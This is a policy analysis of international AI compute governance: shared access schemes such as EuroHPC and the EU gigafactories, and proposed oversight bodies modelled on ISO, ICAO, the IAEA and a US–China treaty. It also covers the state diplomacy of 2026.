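In principle, a country without chips can rent them from abroad, but the poorest countries rent very little. The World Bank estimates that high-income countries bought 84 per cent of American cloud exports in 2023. Lower-middle-income countries bought 2 per cent, and the share of low-income countries rounded to zero.

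A country may not control the data centres it hosts. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which made up 48 per cent of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment value was 56 per cent. The true shares could be higher, since no operator could be identified for 36 per cent of the total value. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

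*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, a 2023 paper, argues that countries in the global south could gain influence over AI by hosting data centres, because they have cheap land and some already host sites for Amazon and Microsoft. A host government has the legal power to inspect or close a data centre on its territory, but it can't make a foreign operator serve local researchers unless the contract requires it. A host country should therefore negotiate a share of the computing time before it approves the site.

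### How EuroHPC shares its supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers and gives out time on them. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on its board, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU and the states share the cost. Investment in supercomputers and "AI Factories", which combine a supercomputer with user support, totals about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

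EuroHPC controls 35 per cent of the computing time on its smaller machines and up to 50 per cent on larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The countries that host the machines keep the rest. Access is free and open to universities, public bodies and companies.

Eligibility depends mostly on where applicants are. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Ukraine, Armenia, Israel and Britain. Tunisia is the only one in Africa, and none are in Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia. EuroHPC shows that countries can share compute across borders, but it does little for countries with the least compute.

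The main types of award appear below, with figures from IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025). A node-hour is one hour's use of a node, which is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. A node may contain several GPUs or none.

| Type of award | Intended users | Size | Length | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
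| Fast Lane | Companies with experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with high-impact AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 3–12 months | 2 weeks |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month |
| Regular | Large projects in any field | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months |
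| Extreme Scale | The largest research projects | 100,000–3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months |

For the two smallest awards, staff check only that the project is technically feasible. An industry panel judges Large Scale applications on innovation and impact. Scientific applications must also show excellence and a sound plan. A committee of scientists and engineers ranks Regular applications (EuroHPC JU, 2025). AI for Science also uses expert reviewers, but it makes awards in the order applications arrive.

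Ranking proposals gives compute time to the strongest ones, but a start-up might run out of money in the four months it takes. A queue is much faster but favours people who already know about the programme and have an application ready.

Users must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, help publicise the results and submit a final report. The report is due within three months of the project's end, and users who miss the deadline may be disqualified, according to *EuroHPC Access*, IZUM's guide to the programme's Slovenian machine. These duties are much lighter than the job logs proposed for large developers. But the supercomputing centres run the hardware, so they could check workloads without relying on what users tell them.

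By December 2025 EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025). That is an average of about 62,000 node-hours per project. The total is a poor measure of AI compute because it combines hours on machines with and without GPUs. An international scheme should report H100-equivalent hours instead.

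Safety is not among the main criteria for any of these awards, although the largest could give a European company enough free compute to exceed the limit above which the strictest treaty proposal would ban training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2.4 million hours on H100s come to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than three times that limit and about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

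### Europe's planned gigafactories

The EU also plans "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips. EuroHPC expected each to cost €4–5 billion and draw 100 to 250 megawatts. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for seven of them, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). It hopes for over €10 billion in public money and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

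Public users might get a smaller share of these sites than of the existing supercomputers. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026) requires other EuroHPC members to at least match any additional EU money for a gigafactory. Member states may offer some of their access time to EuroHPC, mainly for start-ups and small companies, but they don't have to. A negotiating text from the Council of the EU (2025) also let the EU contribute by buying access time in advance, worth up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment.

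Organisations controlled from outside the EU would need an agreement between EuroHPC and their country to use the gigafactories. Such agreements could give poorer countries access, but the regulation does not reserve any computing time for those countries.

### Offers from the UN, India and China

The UN has so far done more to give developing countries a say in AI governance than to give them compute. Its members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and have since created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which owns any chips. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion to pay for skills, data and computing power. If donors provided the full amount and the fund spent it all on chips, it could buy about 88,000 H100s at their release price, fewer than one European gigafactory is supposed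 to have.

India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Narayanan and Danish (2026), in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, credit it with showing how developing countries' priorities can enter global discussions of AI, and they want the new UN bodies to build on that momentum. The governments at the summit took note of a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely, but it does not specify an amount of compute. India has done more at home, where by late 2025 its government had arranged for Indian start-ups and researchers to rent more than 38,000 GPUs at subsidised prices.

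China sponsored a UN resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Neither guarantees any country a fixed amount of compute. Chinese compute reaches developing countries mainly through trade. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators in countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, but those operators' share of investment in AI projects rounded to zero, though the dataset probably misses some Chinese activity. TechRepublic reported that African policymakers were negotiating with Huawei to convert data centres to Chinese chips.

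### A joint laboratory

Some researchers want countries to build an AI laboratory together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members pay according to national income and share machines that few could afford alone. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that proposed the compute consortium, published a plan for a "CERN for AI" in 2025, but no joint AI laboratory on that scale exists.

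Unlike EuroHPC, such a laboratory would have its own staff carry out the research. That would make it easier to protect dangerous models, since the weights could stay in one secure place, but it would also concentrate power in the host country. If the laboratory trained frontier models, it could become another competitor in the race that many of its supporters want to slow. A laboratory limited to safety research would avoid some of these problems, but it would still need powerful models to study.

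| Scheme | Compute delivered | Compute promised |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers | Over 145 million node-hours by December 2025 | More machines, including a second very large one in 2027 |
| EU gigafactories | None | Seven sites with over 100,000 chips each |
| UN fund | None from the fund | No fixed amount; a $3 billion target for skills, data and compute |
| India | Over 38,000 subsidised GPUs for Indian users | No fixed amount for other countries |
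| China | Commercial data centres, mostly not for AI | No fixed amount |
| Joint laboratory | None | Plans without a committed budget |

### What an allocation standard would have to define

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, lists shared compute among the proposals for governing AI, alongside licences for large training runs. A standard for sharing compute would need rules on who benefits and on what terms. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot suggest four tests of fairness: who gets the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a say in the standards, and whether the scheme builds local capacity. A data centre that uses a poor country's water and electricity to serve foreign customers, and employs few local engineers, could fail all four.

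The standard would first need a list of eligible purposes. EuroHPC's rules are a useful starting point. They give any eligible European organisation access for "open science", which is research with freely available results. Checking that results are freely available is easier than checking a promise to benefit society. But some results are dangerous to publish, such as a method for removing a model's safeguards, so the standard would need an exception for them.

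It would then have to divide the hours. From a pool of 100 million H100-equivalent hours, for example, it might reserve 10 million for safety research and 30 million for public goods, such as medical tools and models in neglected languages, and open the rest to competition. Reserved hours left unclaimed after three months could return to the common pool so that chips did not sit idle. Applicants might relabel ordinary AI research as safety research to get the reserved hours, as companies might under a cap on capabilities work. Requiring the results to be published would discourage this in both cases.

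Safety conditions could depend on the size of the award. A Playground award of 5,000 GPU-hours provides at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, so an identity check and a short project description would usually be enough. A user with two million GPU-hours could train a powerful model, so they should have to test it before release and protect its weights from theft.

### Energy, water and carbon

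*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* calls compute the part of a national AI programme with the heaviest physical footprint. An impact assessment, like the one the compute consortium would carry out, could start from a simple formula:

E = G × P × F

Here E is the electricity used in kilowatt-hours, G is the number of GPU-hours, P is the power drawn by each chip in kilowatts, and F allows for cooling and other overheads. Multiplying E by the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour gives the carbon emissions, and multiplying E by the site's water use per kilowatt-hour gives the total water use.

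The largest industrial EuroHPC award, 2.4 million GPU-hours, would use about 2.9 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, assuming 1 kilowatt per chip and an overhead factor of 1.2. This would emit about 144 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a clean grid (50 grams per kilowatt-hour) and about 2,000 tonnes on a coal-heavy one (700 grams). If cooling takes a litre of water per kilowatt-hour, the project would also use 2.9 million litres, which matters far more in a desert than in Finland. A full assessment would include the environmental impact of making the chips.

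*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* treats these costs as limits that jobs must satisfy, and looks for combinations of sites and network routes that stay within them. This approach can conflict with a country's wish to build data centres at home. A dry country with a coal-heavy grid might do less environmental damage by using guaranteed hours on a Nordic machine, but it would give up the jobs and control a local site can bring. A standard could require an assessment of both options and leave the choice to the country.

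### Would wider access spread risk?

Each additional organisation with a large amount of compute, including a shared facility, might train a dangerous model, have its model weights stolen or need inspecting. A gigafactory with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could do enough training within a year to break even the loosest training ban in the treaty proposals, so a treaty that limited private clusters but not public ones would leave a serious gap.

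The usual reply is that most useful work needs far less compute than frontier training. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Democratizing AI systems as DPGs*, which summarises a policy brief for the G20, recommends public compute along with smaller models for particular tasks. The examples at the start of this section support that approach, since the 33 million GPU-hours for one large training run would be enough for about 110,000 language adaptations. A programme could therefore help many people without giving any of them enough compute to train a frontier model.

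Small awards add little risk, so it makes sense to concentrate supervision on large ones. A recipient could use a small award to remove the safeguards from an existing open model, which takes little compute, but someone who wants to do that can rent a few chips without applying to a public programme that checks identities.

Developing countries object instead that others would set the conditions. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* asks whether AI infrastructure will be designed with the global south or merely delivered to it. Researchers who depend on a foreign cluster can lose access overnight if the provider's government changes its policy, and a chip with remote controls creates the same dependence even in their own building. Developing countries could also reasonably object to inspections of a 10²³ FLOP project while companies in the donor countries train models thousands of times larger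 with fewer checks.

A fair scheme would apply the same safety thresholds to donors and recipients, and give recipients seats on the board that sets them. EuroHPC similarly gives every participating state a seat on its board. A scheme could also guarantee access for several years and publish the grounds for withdrawing it. The provider would still need the power to suspend a dangerous job at once, but the country could keep using the rest of its compute hours while an independent panel heard the user's appeal.

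## Who would write, monitor and enforce the standards

An international register, inspection system or cap would need a board to set its rules, just as a scheme for sharing computing time does. Most proposals for such an organisation borrow from another industry. The simplest option is to leave this to technical standards bodies, such as ISO. More ambitious designs would certify whole countries, as civil aviation does, or create an inspection agency like the IAEA. The most restrictive is a treaty that the United States and China would run themselves.

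| Question | Technical standards bodies | Certification of countries | Inspection agency | US–China treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | National standards bodies | Any country, perhaps starting with a small group | Probably US allies first | The United States and China, then as many others as possible |
| Who votes? | In ISO, the national bodies | A board of countries with and without leading AI companies, plus experts | Undecided; the IAEA reserves seats for advanced nuclear countries | The United States and China, each with a veto |
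| Who inspects? | Independent auditors, if anyone | National regulators, which the organisation audits | The agency's own auditors | Treaty staff, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| What follows a violation? | Loss of a certificate | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Loss of access to new chips | Questions, inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Why join? | Easier trade | Access to markets and chips | Access to chips and help with using AI | Continued use of chips, and assurance about rivals |

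### Technical standards bodies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that ISO has published more than 24,500 standards. In many industries, independent certifiers audit companies against a standard, and an accreditation body audits the certifiers. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable forestry, has more than forty certifiers and one accreditor. Certified wood can sell for a higher price, so companies seek certification even where no law requires it. Few customers would pay more for a model because its developer had counted FLOP correctly, so compliance with a compute standard would probably have to be required by law.

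The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develops electrical standards, has its testing bodies review one another and bars countries from repeating each other's tests. If standards for AI compute followed the same rule, Brazil would accept a chip count by an approved auditor in Japan.

These bodies already have standards for some of the quantities a compute standard would use. IEEE 754 defines 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers, although its 2019 edition leaves out the 8-bit formats that many AI chips now use. The ISO/IEC 30134 series defines measures for data centres, including water use, carbon, how busy the servers are, and power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The ITU's recommendation L.1300 gives advice on running data centres efficiently, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023,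 covers how organisations should manage their AI systems. A regulator could use these standards to compare the efficiency of two data centres, but not to work out how many H100-equivalents a company owns or how much compute a training run took.

The American and Chinese standards bodies both belong to ISO, so neither country would have to join anything new to agree on a rule for counting compute. The main risk is that companies write the rule to suit themselves. The Forest Stewardship Council tries to prevent this in its own standards by dividing its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power.

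### Certifying countries, as in civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how each country oversees aviation and publishes the results. It leaves enforcement to national regulators. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards.

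Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization for civilian AI, which would certify countries that had adopted the international standards and were able to enforce them. The standards might require licences for large training projects, for the companies that run them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would account for every such chip it bought, turn away unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

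The organisation would also need to check whether these laws worked in practice. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, judges each country on 11 outcomes and publishes lists of those with weak controls. A similar test for compute could identify a country that passed a register law but never inspected a data centre.

Trager and colleagues suggest that, as a condition of certification, members refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export chips to those countries. Governments often leave it to others to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this rule a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. However, if a very large market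 left, other countries might leave too in order to keep trading with it.

National regulators would inspect companies in their own countries, so foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. ICAO similarly helps countries that fail its audits. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

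### Aircraft and models

Officials can turn away an aircraft when it tries to land, but an AI model is harder to keep out because it can run in one country and serve customers in another, or its weights can spread online. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their import rule would be especially difficult to apply now that AI writes so much code. A car might contain ten lines of code written by an uncertified chatbot without the manufacturer or a customs officer knowing. The export rule is more practical because chips are physical goods and few companies make them.

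An airworthiness certificate also covers a machine that changes slowly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to regulating individual AI models because their capabilities and risks increasingly depend on the software around them and the compute used to run them. A model's certificate could therefore be out of date after a software update. Certifying a country's regulator partly avoids this problem, since the regulator can respond to such changes.

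But a country's certificate is only as reliable as its regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns about American proposals modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises stockbrokers. The paper compares companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but conflicts of interest among the public governors can still shift the board's priorities.

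The great powers also agree more about aviation than about AI. They all want to avoid plane crashes, but they may want to slow down or spy on a rival's AI industry. For this reason, Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organisation they propose should belong to the UN, and suggest it could instead be an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and companies.

The design excludes military AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into a military laboratory and keep its certificate. Disciplining the United States would also be hard. If the organisation refused to certify it, other countries would have to stop buying American AI, and most have no comparable supplier.

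### Four institutions on the nuclear model

The IAEA, founded in 1957, both promotes nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a similar body for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, along with three institutions to support it.

- **National regulation.** Developers would assess the risks before a frontier training run and protect their models from theft. Regulators would audit data centres and could eventually decide whether a risky model may be released.
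- **An International AI Agency.** It would turn national rules into common safeguards, monitor compliance and help countries use AI.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to countries that did not follow the safeguards.
- **An allied partnership.** The United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training together at secure sites.

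The plan would enforce the standards by controlling access to chips. A company that broke the national rules could lose permission to accumulate chips, and a country that ignored the agency could not import them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, similarly restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards.

Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. The agency could grow out of the government institutes that already test AI models, as they share their methods and agree on the best ones. Inspections would come last; the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before its members agreed on a model for them. The chip agreement could start sooner, with a register based on reports from as few as six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible.

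The fourth institution would replace competition among the allies with a joint project, but a partnership limited to American allies would not end competition with China. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* goes further and asks governments to reconsider an international monopoly on advanced AI, an idea that many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear technology in its early years. Inspectors would have less to watch if only one project could lawfully build advanced AI, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty.

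### Uranium and chips

Enriched uranium and AI chips are both scarce, expensive inputs that only a few organisations can make. Belfield notes that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one, in which each type of dual-use equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. New chips also quickly make older ones uncompetitive, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Highly enriched uranium is also suspicious wherever it is found, but an inspector who finds a thousand AI chips learns little about what their owner intends. And a thief can copy a model without training it again, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium. Belfield answers critics who call AI intangible by pointing out that frontier training needs enormous physical facilities. That is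 true of training, but it doesn't help control a model that already exists. Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training removed the need for large sites.

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, while an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could power about 100 H100s. An AI agency could copy the IAEA's methods only if it monitored the largest sites and left out small clusters.

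### State facilities and private firms

Governments built the first nuclear facilities, while private companies lead AI development. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules. An agency would therefore need rules it could update quickly, and each member would need laws that bind its companies.

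Private ownership does not prevent inspection. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and a 1998 American law applied the international ban on chemical weapons to private companies. Trade secrets are a bigger problem. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

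The nuclear comparison is weakest on who gets inspected. The NPT requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that similarly exempted leading powers would spare the United States and China, the two countries with the most compute, from inspection. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could inspect most of the world's compute if the United States admitted its inspectors, but it would give the United States no assurance about China.

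### A treaty run by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that would begin with the United States and China. It would stop progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will to sign it today.

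The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Every decision to act would need consensus. A technical body would run the system. In an emergency, its director could change thresholds for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Taiwan makes most leading AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so the draft suggests copying the existing arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the NPT.

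Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and put it in a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into a monitored building, and their owners would use them remotely. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and ask permission before moving chips. The deadline looks realistic for large data centres, most of which intelligence agencies already know about, but not for clusters as small as three servers.

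Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. Members could usually buy chips from each other. Sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory could keep supplying a country for years after that country left the treaty. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines. The council could also limit annual production, so that no country built up spare capacity.

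Inspectors would monitor the declared chips continuously. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. This rule would reach far beyond the leading companies. A French university, for example, would need both inspectors' written approval to train even the 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's examples.

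The draft also bans some research, because Scher and colleagues fear that better algorithms would eventually make even home computers dangerous. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, so tracking many of them may be feasible. But a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

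A country that joined the treaty could keep using its chips for existing models and might gain access to other members' computing facilities. For the United States and China, the main benefit would be assurance that the other had stopped too. That makes the treaty more attractive to a government that already fears superintelligence than to one that expects to build it safely.

### What would happen after a violation

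If China suspected that an undeclared American site was training a forbidden model, the United States would have 36 hours under the draft to acknowledge China's complaint and five days to explain. China could then ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council agreed, inspectors would get access within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

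But the council decides by consensus, so the United States could block the inspection or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out the convention's safeguard, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A two-member council could adopt a similar rule by requiring both countries to agree to cancel an inspection.

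Even without a veto, the procedure would be slow compared with the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to reach the capability the treaty forbids. The explanation and the wait for access could take six days, plus the time the council spends deliberating. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about a month to reach the treaty's limit, so inspectors could still get there in time if somebody noticed the site early. A site with 10,000 would need only three days. At a large declared site, only inspectors who were already there could respond fast enough.

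If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also lets a member act alone when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. That member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre after trying other measures, or immediately in an emergency. It would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

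Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. Those attackers were much stronger than their target. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers, and the country attacked would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate. The threat is therefore most credible against smaller countries, but the treaty depends mainly on the United States and China.

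Withdrawal raises the same problem. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered chips before leaving. One that left to use those chips would probably refuse, as North Korea kept its nuclear programme when it left the NPT. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as kill switches that let each power shut down the other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could seize the chips. Either would make leaving harder, but would also give each side a way to attack the other's economy.

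The milder designs, by contrast, may fail to stop a violator. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto a response. Belfield proposes withholding chips, but a violator would keep those it already has. Certification can work faster, because each government can restrict trade on its own. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had taken off there crashed.

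In a discussion of American law, War on the Rocks distinguishes creating an evaluator from giving someone authority to act on its findings. Aviation has both, since ICAO evaluates and national regulators act. The US–China treaty gives its members a great deal of authority, but it has no evaluator that can find against either the United States or China.

### Proposals made in 2026

Several prominent proposals from 2026 are national. OpenAI's June blueprint, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) examines, describes a framework for the US federal government. In October the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and mostly welcomes it. Such arrangements could give the United States some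 of the oversight that an international body would certify, but voluntary promises would be a weak basis for certification.

On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need not wait for new verification technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026) also argues for limits on development and deployment that independent auditors could check. Auditors could start work before a system of special chips would be ready, but they would learn only about companies that let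 them in and could easily miss a secret military project.

An international body would also need funding that did not make it depend on the companies it supervised. SCSP, an American think tank, proposes that countries pay most of the costs of a new forum in proportion to their votes. Companies would pay a smaller part, divided according to their market value. This would limit corporate influence but give rich countries more votes.

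### From shared definitions to limits

Governments can begin without settling on one design. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and admit others later. The AI Futures Project sees a case for starting with American regulation, partly because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal. Scher and colleagues describe a path that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and chip tracking by both countries.

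Shared definitions are the easiest place to begin, because standards bodies could publish a rule for counting chips and training compute without deciding who must report. The work could stall once companies expected a law to use the rule, since each would want a version that kept its own models below the law's threshold. Negotiators could reduce this pressure by agreeing on the rule before anyone discussed the threshold.

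The next step would be mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's reports and audits so that developers don't have to prepare the same evidence several times. Different thresholds would make this harder. The EU's main duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP and South Korea's at 10²⁶, so the EU might have no Korean report to accept for a model between the two. Each country would also have to trust that the other's regulator will still exist after the next election.

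Rivals could introduce inspections in stages, first exchanging confidential lists of their data centres and giving notice of large training runs, then testing inspection methods at a few sites. Fear of spying is the most likely obstacle. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. An AI agreement would be harder to verify without visits, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show what a chip is computing.

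Limits would be the hardest step, because the countries with the most compute would have to give up the most. There are precedents for setting limits below what countries already have, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. According to research by Crootof described in CNAS (2022), weapons bans are more likely to work when they are narrow and clearly defined, and countries resist giving up weapons that have proved useful. A limit in FLOP is fairly clear, but a ban on research that "materially" advances superintelligence would lead to constant argument.

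Moving in stages also gives a dishonest government more time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues note this problem with their own suggestion to register the largest data centres before smaller ones. Countries could reduce the risk by recording new chips as soon as they agreed on how to count them, without waiting to agree on inspections or limits.

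## Why states have not agreed

The presidents of the United States and China met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep talking, but they did not agree to limit compute. Governments want different things from a standard, and even those that wanted the same limit would need to believe that the others were keeping to it.

### What governments want and fear

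The US government mainly wants to stay ahead in AI. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, traces the present policy to February 2025, when Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, the State Department official Jacob Helberg described a race to build the best technology, make American-led systems "the global default" and secure the supply chains behind them, which he fears rivals will use for political pressure. A cap on compute would interfere with these aims, because the United States has the most compute to lose, but an international method of counting compute would not.

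Chinese officials call for cooperation and object to being left out. In November 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles around it, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report. China also wants relief from American export controls, which it says hold back its companies. A standard that came with access to chips would suit China, but one that froze each country's compute at today's level would lock in the American lead. Neither the ministry's statement nor President Xi Jinping's public remarks named a limit that China would accept, so the calls for cooperation have required little of China.

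The European Union already has compute thresholds in law and wants to keep the power to set them. According to 凤凰网, some member states worry that American supply chain rules are so broad that they could restrict Europe's own technology policy and regulation. The EU also has reason to fear a cap based on existing compute holdings, because its planned gigafactories have not been built yet.

Middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and the Gulf states want a dependable supply of chips and a place in the industry. They mainly fear that a decision in Washington or Beijing could cut them off. On 15 November 2026, for example, the State Department listed Singapore among the partners in a new supply chain declaration. The next day, the Commerce Department announced the export rule that requires sellers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to most buyers there.

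Countries with little compute have mostly pressed for access and a say in UN bodies rather than taking positions on limits, so their views on limits are harder to document. Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). This suggests that some smaller economies see American technology as their best route to AI. Countries with little compute also have the most to lose from a cap imposed before they have built computing capacity of their own.

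Many governments have also made a commitment that is hard to reconcile with a strict standard. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a Pax Silica declaration on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A common way of counting chips would be compatible with that, but requiring a licence for every large training run probably would not.

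### The three summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. On the flight home he said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When reporters asked which guardrails, he replied "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The American news site NOTUS reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the two countries would establish a safety protocol covering who gets to use AI. The Next Web read Trump's remarks more as a signal about procedure than as an announcement of policy. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, saying the meeting had made the two countries' handling of AI more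 pragmatic.

Before the September summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's remarks at the White House that day do not fit this description, since he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported.

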